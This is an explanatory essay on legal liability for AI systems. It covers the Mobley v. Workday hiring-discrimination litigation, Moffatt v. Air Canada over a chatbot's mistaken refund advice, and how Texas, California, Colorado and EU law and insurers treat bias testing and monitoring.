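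## Liability for a screening tool: Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a US lawsuit over whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination when employers use it. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. No court has found its tools biased. The rulings so far have settled which claims can go ahead and what evidence the plaintiffs can demand. The plaintiffs can't demand Workday's own bias tests.

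### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court held that one man's experience couldn't show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the tools he was alleging to be discriminatory. Mobley tried again, arguing that the employers came from many industries and had Workday in common. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California then let part of the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

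When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing describes such a motion as a legal "So what?"

The rejections would be weak proof of bias. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But someone with a 2% chance each time, perhaps because they applied for very competitive jobs, would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. The speed of the 1:50 a.m. rejection suggests that software sent it, but software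 applying an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, would be just as fast as AI.

### What a plaintiff has to show

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She let the claims of *disparate impact*, which require no intent, proceed. To prove them, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. An impact ratio, as used in New York's bias audits, is evidence only of the disparity itself.

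The employer can still defend a practice that has a disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, it must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, makes the defence easier. The employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted a city's decision to give proportionately larger raises to newer police officers, who tended to be younger. The city wanted to match pay in nearby forces, and it didn't matter that there might have been other reasonable ways to do so.

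If a hiring tool favours experience with a recent computer program, and fewer older applicants have that experience, the employer could defend the preference under the ADEA by showing that it was reasonable. If the same preference disadvantaged Black applicants, the employer would have to show that the job required the experience, and a plaintiff could propose a short training course instead.

Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have said they can't. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, rejecting an argument based on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could raise the point again after a final judgment,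 so the plaintiffs might win at trial and then lose the age claim on appeal.

### Why the law can reach a software vendor

The federal laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Lin held that Workday isn't an employment agency, because Mobley, who had found the jobs himself, hadn't plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she concluded that an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has given it a traditional part of the employer's role, such as rejecting applicants.

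This doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools play a part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Workday argued that the word "agent" in these laws only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It relied on an earlier appeals court decision that employees can't sue individual supervisors under them. Judge Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late. She also held that the decision didn't apply, because supervisors have limited resources and work under an employer's close control, and Mobley's complaint didn't describe Workday that way. Workday also argued that if agents were liable, the separate rules for employment agencies would be pointless. She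 answered that finding candidates, as employment agencies do, is a different function from deciding whom to reject.

Her best argument was a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but its customers don't. The customers have no intent to discriminate, so without agent liability nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a good reason for the law to reach some vendors, but the vendor in the example has more control over the outcome than Workday says it has.

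One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the match a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can turn it off, and Workday says its AI can't reject anyone without the employer taking some part. Judge Lin has said that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. But if the evidence shows that recruiters mostly ignored the ratings, the agent theory could fail even if she was right about the law.

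In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday runs its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants outside California may also be able to rely on the state's law.

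The same ruling let a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer proceed with a claim that hiring tools can infer illness from gaps in employment for medical leave or treatment. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That would help against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it is a weak defense against a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage people who took medical leave without identifying them as ill.

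### More than 15,000 people join

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which people must sign up to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this a "low bar". The plaintiffs needed substantial allegations of a common policy but did not have to prove that it was harmful.

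The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, that the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. The court left open whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation.

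Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to withhold notice. She later included tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, although Workday called HiredScore a separate product. PPC Land reports that she left differences between the scoring algorithms for a later stage.

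In January 2026 Judge Lin criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers, saying the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. She wrote in her order, published by Justia, that they seemed not to have opened whole volumes of Workday's documents for months.

More than 15,000 people joined the case by the 7 March 2026 deadline, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). On 14 September the plaintiffs also asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover people who never joined.

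Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

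That comparison weakens any argument based on rejections alone, but it is poor evidence that the tools are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. If a tool cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 7.6% to 5%, it would remove a third of their offers, but their rejection rate would rise only from 92.4% to 95%. The people who joined the case are also likely to be those with many rejections. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success at the same employers before and after those employers turned the feature on.

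Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Workday's bias tests stay private

Workday has tested its tools for bias, and the results could help it in court. If older and younger applicants with similar skills got similar scores, the plaintiffs would struggle to show that the tool caused a disparity. If the scores differed, a bias test alone wouldn't be a defence under Title VII. Workday would also need a study showing that the scores measure something the job requires.

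A bad audit result could harm Workday more than having no result, because it might show both that there was a disparity and that Workday knew about it. In 2024 Judge Lin cited an appeals court ruling that an employer's awareness of a policy's adverse effects does not by itself prove intent. But she said Mobley could ask to restore his intentional discrimination claims if he found evidence of intent. A memo showing that managers saw a disparity and kept it because they wanted younger staff would be such evidence.

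By June 2025 the plaintiffs were seeking applicants' demographics, audit results and details of the algorithms, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, had asked for further arguments by 30 May (Beeler, 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), but the plaintiffs' lawyers never filed them. On 29 May 2026 she ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data private.

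Her reason was *attorney-client privilege*, which lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that having a lawyer order the tests would not have been enough to establish privilege. Workday said its lawyers had also chosen the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it hadn't given the data to a regulator.

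The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. A vendor may therefore be able to advertise its testing to customers while keeping the results secret.

A reasonable argument for the privilege is that a company may decide not to test if it expects its opponents to obtain every bad result, and then nobody finds the problem. But the privilege also lets a company publish its good results and withhold its bad ones. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend putting bias testing under the direction of lawyers. That advice suits both their clients and their own business.

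The protection has limits. If Workday relied on its test results at trial, it would normally have to show the plaintiffs those results and related material. Tests that engineers run to decide which version of a tool to release would be harder to protect because they serve a business purpose. An audit that an employer publishes under New York's law isn't confidential. Beeler's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts it sharply with earlier decisions on AI material.

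Privilege normally doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as who applied and how they scored. The plaintiffs could run their own bias test with those records, but Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday's contracts make the customer the owner of that data. The contracts let Workday disclose it under a court order, but Beeler held that this didn't give Workday the legal right to obtain the data on demand, which the rules for gathering evidence require. Some employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday.

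Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. The expert left it out because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. If the age claim fails on that ground, that won't show that the tool treats older people fairly. The judge had suggested using graduation years to estimate age, which would be imperfect but much better than nothing. New York's audits couldn't provide the missing analysis, because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

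Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it hires with the same AI tools. She considered the reports relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. Some of them are standard federal reports that count employees by race, sex and type of job, so they contain no ages and little information about the people Workday rejected.

### What an average over many employers can prove

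Workday argues that its tools may affect applicants differently at each employer. Judge Lin answered in 2025 that such differences don't defeat the initial case if statistics show a net disparate impact from a common policy. Her reasoning makes sense for deciding whether the tool itself is biased, but the result depends on how the statistician calculates the average.

Here is an invented example in which neither employer favours younger applicants:

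| | Younger applicants who advance | Older applicants who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both together | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.30, although each employer's ratio is 1. The disparity arises only because older people apply more often to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. To avoid this error, a statistician should compare applicants for the same or similar jobs before combining the results.

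An average can also hide a disparity if it includes applications that the AI never scored. Suppose a feature lowers older applicants' impact ratio to 0.70 at employers that turn it on, and the ratio is 1.0 elsewhere. If 112 of about 610 similar employers use it, roughly the mix in Workday's filing, the overall ratio is about 0.94. A plaintiff looking at that figure would see almost nothing wrong, and a vendor could cite it as reassurance.

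As with New York's pooled audits, even a correct average is weak evidence about any one employer. An employer that wants to know whether its applicants are at a disadvantage has to test its own data, and a small employer may have too few applicants to get a clear answer.

Judge Lin noted that the court could decide first whether Workday is liable and must change its practices, and only later what each person is owed. A sound average could support an order to change the tool even if it didn't show that Mobley or anyone else would have got a particular job.

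### How contracts divide the risk

Workday is the only defendant, but its customers could face similar claims. Federal agencies say employers remain responsible for discriminatory outcomes from AI tools they use, even if a vendor built them, HR Brew reports. A vendor and an employer can agree by contract on which of them ultimately pays, but they can't take away an applicant's right to sue either one.

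Companies usually do this with an *indemnity clause*, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Its value depends on its exceptions and any cap. Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year for a hiring tool and settles a discrimination case for $5 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer bears the other $4.8 million.

An exception for losses caused by the customer's settings could matter just as much. Workday's main defence is that customers choose which features to use and make the hiring decisions themselves. A vendor that wins in court with this argument could reuse it to deny indemnity to a customer whose contract has such an exception. An employer should therefore want the indemnity clause to cover the tool's recommendations even when its own recruiters make the final decision.

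The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to audit their vendors and ask for documentation. A vendor may be reluctant to share its most useful tests, because showing privileged results to an employer would usually end the privilege. The employer can more easily get the vendor to agree, before signing, to run a separate, non-privileged test on the employer's own applicants and report any change to the scoring model. The test would give the employer figures about its own hiring, but a plaintiff could demand them too.

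## What legal protection testing gives a company

The legal protection a company gets from testing its AI system depends on how the law treats testing. Testing can be a *duty*, so that failing to test is itself a violation. It can be a *defence*, which defeats a claim that would otherwise succeed, or grounds for a *presumption* of reasonable care, which the other side then has to disprove. Test results can also simply be *evidence*, which either side may use. Without a special AI law, a company usually has to rely on its test results as evidence.

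### A chatbot's advice about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website that said the discount wasn't available after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but got no refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

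In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. To win on this ground, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money.

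Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He held that a company must take reasonable care to make sure its statements are accurate and not misleading, and that Air Canada had not done so. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but didn't explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot or check one against the other.

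### Could monitoring records have helped Air Canada?

Monitoring records could have helped Air Canada only on the question of negligence, because the chatbot's answer would still have been wrong and Moffatt would still have relied on it. But Air Canada didn't even tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no evidence of care to weigh.

If the airline had shown that it compared 500 chatbot answers a week with its policy pages, that the bereavement answer had been correct until 10 November, and that staff fixed it two days later, it could have argued that reasonable care doesn't require perfection. The argument might still have failed, because Rivers also wrote that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", which leaves little room for honest mistakes.

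The airline's real records would probably have been less favorable, because its own page contradicted the chatbot and a simple comparison should have caught the error. Mondaq's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may have given pre-scripted replies, which seems likely because Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted chatbot repeats the same mistake until someone changes the script, and a single employee could have found this mistake by reading the script. A company whose language model misstates a policy once in 1,000 conversations would have a better case if it could show regular testing.

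Withholding records can also hurt a company. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had wouldn't have helped it, and accepted a fare of $380 per flight. Another tribunal might make the same assumption about a company that monitors its chatbot but doesn't produce the logs. Producing the logs is also risky because they may show that other customers got the same answer. If 1,000 people had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$651,000.

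Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. But Rivers reached it without relying on an AI statute, and a company elsewhere could lose a similar case under ordinary negligence law.

### Texas: a defence for violations found by testing

The Texas AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the most explicit legal protection for testing. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. The defence also covers violations discovered through other people's feedback or by following state agencies' guidelines. The defence doesn't require the company to fix the violations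 it finds.

The statute seems to protect a company that substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only if the company discovers the violation through "an internal review process". Lawyers sometimes describe following a framework as a separate defence, and Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* lists it that way. The statute's wording is clumsy and a court might read it more generously, but a company that adopts a framework and never looks for violations is taking a risk.

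The act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, unless the state proves otherwise. A company gets this presumption whether or not it has tested anything. The act doesn't mention reasonable care anywhere else, so it is unclear how much the presumption protects a company.

A more serious limit is that the act bans only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A bias test can find a disparity, but it can't normally show why someone built or kept the system. The defence therefore protects companies that discover intentional discrimination, which their tests are unlikely to detect.

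Only the state can enforce the act, mainly through its attorney general, who must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The company has to document the fix and change its policies where necessary. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't, plus up to $40,000 a day if a violation continues.

After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may also demand a company's performance metrics and a general description of its monitoring. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out that the act combines a short list of intentional harms with wider powers to investigate. A company may therefore have to hand over figures that show no violation of this act but could support a case under another law.

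### California: evidence for either side

California's rules on automated decisions in employment make "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant in a discrimination case. The tests' quality, efficacy, recency and scope, their results, and the employer's response are also relevant (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025). The state announced the rules' final approval in the Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), and they took effect on 1 October 2025.

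Under California's employment AI rules, a court weighs a company's testing along with everything else, and a thorough test that found a large disparity could help the plaintiff win. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) calls testing an affirmative defence, which overstates the protection, because proving an affirmative defence defeats the claim.

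Employers don't have to test, but the rules pressure them to. In Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025), the employment lawyer David Walton calls them "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, along with applicants' race, sex and national origin. A plaintiff who obtains these records may be able to run the test the employer skipped, although many applicants may have left the demographic questions blank.

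A bill from the California Legislature's 2019–2020 session would have created a legal presumption in favour of employers that kept records of their testing and gave them to the state on request. The 2025 rules contain no such presumption.

### Colorado: a duty repealed before it began

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed the act's rules would have been presumed to have taken that care. The act would also have given a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk framework.

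None of this took effect. The start date was first moved from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government.

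Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Under the new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), a company that uses automated tools in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must notify people. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

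Companies must keep records of their compliance for three years. These may include changes made to reduce harm, but the act doesn't require anyone to measure a disparity, and it gives a company no credit for doing so. The act also states that complying with it is no defence under other laws.

### The EU: a duty to monitor

The EU AI Act requires *providers*, broadly the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market under their own name, to monitor those systems throughout their lifetime, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. Providers must collect, document and analyse performance data to check that a system still meets the act's requirements. Deployers, which use the systems, must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring them and keep logs for at least six months, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs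 will miss*.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the rules for AI used in areas such as employment and credit assessment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment delays Article 72 in practice, though not formally. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the later dates apply to the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But those three sections define which systems are high-risk and what standards they must meet, so providers have no standards to monitor against until the sections apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which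 would leave some providers only three months to use them.

Article 72 gives no defence to a provider that monitored its system well but still caused harm. EU privacy law makes bias testing harder by tightly restricting the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a company test or monitor? | What a test record is worth |
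|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, as in *Moffatt* | In force | No, but it must take reasonable care | Evidence of care or its absence |
| Texas AI act | In force | No | A defence if testing discovers the violation |
| California employment rules | In force | No | Evidence for either side |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Due on 1 January 2027 | No | Nothing under the act itself |
| EU AI Act | Main high-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Proof that the company met its duty |

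None of these laws gives a company a presumption of reasonable care in return for testing. Texas gives that presumption to everyone, whether or not they test, and Colorado repealed its version of the presumption. New York City's hiring law remains unusual in the US because it requires a bias audit.

### The federal retreat and private lawsuits

Bias tests matter most under US law when a company can be liable for disparate impact, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing that liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to make enforcement a low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks for disparate impact in July, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its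 rules on credit discrimination.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims, which helps people who were refused a mortgage. Claims over other loans are less certain, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it. Borrowers have up to five years to sue under that act. Plaintiffs also have to obtain the data and pay for experts without a federal agency's help.

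States can still bring cases as well. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact. A lender therefore can't assume that it is safer not to test.

### A dashboard that nobody reads

Suppose an online lender receives 1,000 applications from White customers and 1,000 from Black customers each month from January to March 2027. It approves 60% of the White applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.75. At the end of each month, its dashboard sends a warning to a shared mailbox that nobody opens.

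In April an analyst investigates and finds that one input, the time applicants have lived at their current address, causes half the gap without making the model more accurate. Removing it would have raised the approval rate for Black applicants to 52.5%, or 75 more loans a month. If the lender had acted on January's warning at once, it would have approved 150 more people in February and March.

In a private lawsuit under federal law, a plaintiff could use the dashboard as evidence of the disparity and the analyst's work to show a cause and a better alternative. The ignored warnings make it hard for the lender to argue that the problem was undetectable, though they don't by themselves prove that it meant to discriminate. Federal credit law lets lenders keep some voluntary self-tests private if they correct likely violations, but this lender corrected nothing for three months. The privilege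 also doesn't cover results taken from ordinary loan records, the source of a dashboard's figures.

The disparity alone doesn't violate Texas's AI act, though the attorney general could demand the dashboard's metrics after a complaint. If the lender were a federally insured bank, it would count as complying with the act's discrimination rule as long as it followed all banking laws.

The case changes if investigators find an email showing that a manager kept the address input because it excluded Black borrowers. The lender might then claim the testing defence, whose literal wording could protect it even though it left the model running. A court might reject that reading, since a company can hardly "discover" discrimination that its own manager intended.

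California's employment rules don't cover loans. Bloomberg Government reports that the state's separate privacy rules do cover lending, and that they call for risk assessments that address discrimination but don't call for a statistical audit. If the same warnings had come from the lender's hiring tool, the employment rules would apply. The lender's monthly testing would then count in its favour, but its failure to respond to the warnings would count heavily against it. A company that had never tested would also look bad, though the plaintiff would have to do more work to prove a disparity.

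Colorado's new act does cover loans, but a lender would violate it by failing to explain refusals to borrowers, not by ignoring the warnings. The attorney general would normally allow 60 days to fix the violation, but doesn't have to if the lender broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly.

If borrowers sued successfully under the state's existing discrimination laws, a court would divide the fault between the lender and the vendor that developed the model. The dashboard's warnings would help the vendor by showing what the lender could have known, unless the vendor had received them too. Colorado's act voids contract clauses that would make the vendor pay for the lender's own violations.

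A European lender would face the main high-risk rules only from December 2027. If it had developed the model itself, it would probably breach Article 72 by collecting figures that nobody analysed. If it had bought the model, according to VDE, a German engineering association, it could meet its monitoring duty by following financial-services rules on internal governance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also lets financial institutions keep logs with the records that financial law already requires. But if a lender has reason to think the model endangers people's fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the model. That would be difficult if nobody reads the warnings.

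### What insurers cover

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using optional standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The exclusions would have made little difference to a claim like Moffatt's, which was over a lost discount, because these policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel. The exclusions matter more to a company whose chatbot defames someone.

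The lender's model produces scores, not text or images, so a generative AI exclusion probably wouldn't apply to it. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI, which would include a credit model.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures and use test results to decide what to cover and at what price. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy pays out if the model's performance later falls too far. In an example given at the launch, the policy might pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

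Such a policy needs a precise test. With 200 questions in each round, chance is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but it could easily explain a fall to 93%. The contract also has to specify who or what grades the answers. If a judge model grades them, an update to that model could trigger or prevent a payment.

An insurer loses money if it relies on a test that is too lenient, so it has a better reason to be strict than an auditor whose client wants a good result. But it has little reason to test for harms that its policy excludes.

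The lender could also lose its insurance over unread warnings. If it told its insurer that it monitored for bias every month, the insurer might try to cancel the policy, arguing that nobody looked at the results. Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy in 2022, alleging that a customer had misdescribed its login security, and the two sides agreed to end the policy. A lender that renewed its insurance in March without mentioning the warnings could face a similar dispute.

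### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Critics object that a company can take these steps without improving its system, for example by choosing an easy test, running it every month and filing the results. The Texas defence is open to this criticism because it doesn't require the company to repair its system, and a company can buy much of the documentation for a risk framework from a consultant.

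Supporters reply that without protection, companies have a reason not to test. The same argument supports letting Workday keep its bias tests private. If the lender had never built a dashboard, it would have no ignored warnings to explain. It would still have refused the 150 additional people it could have approved, but perhaps nobody would have calculated that number.

This reply is persuasive, but it supports a narrower protection than Texas offers. Colorado's repealed defence required a company to cure the violation, and the federal privilege for lenders' self-tests requires corrective action. Rules like these could protect a lender that promptly removed the address input, but not one that ignored its warnings.

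Legislators would still have to decide what counts as a repair. Removing that input would raise the lender's impact ratio to 0.875, above the four-fifths mark, but half the original gap would remain. Some of the remaining gap might have another avoidable cause, but a lender allowed to stop once its ratio reached 0.8 would have little reason to look for it.

California discourages companies from avoiding tests by making a lack of testing relevant too. But it can't guarantee that a bad result won't be used against a careful employer, and employers may still try to keep tests private by conducting them through lawyers. The EU requires providers to monitor their systems, but a provider could still fill in the Commission's template and learn little from the data.

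There seems to be no public evidence yet on whether the Texas defence has led companies to test more or to fix more of what they find. The attorney general could collect some, because the act lets investigators ask companies how they measure their systems' performance and how they deal with problems after release.
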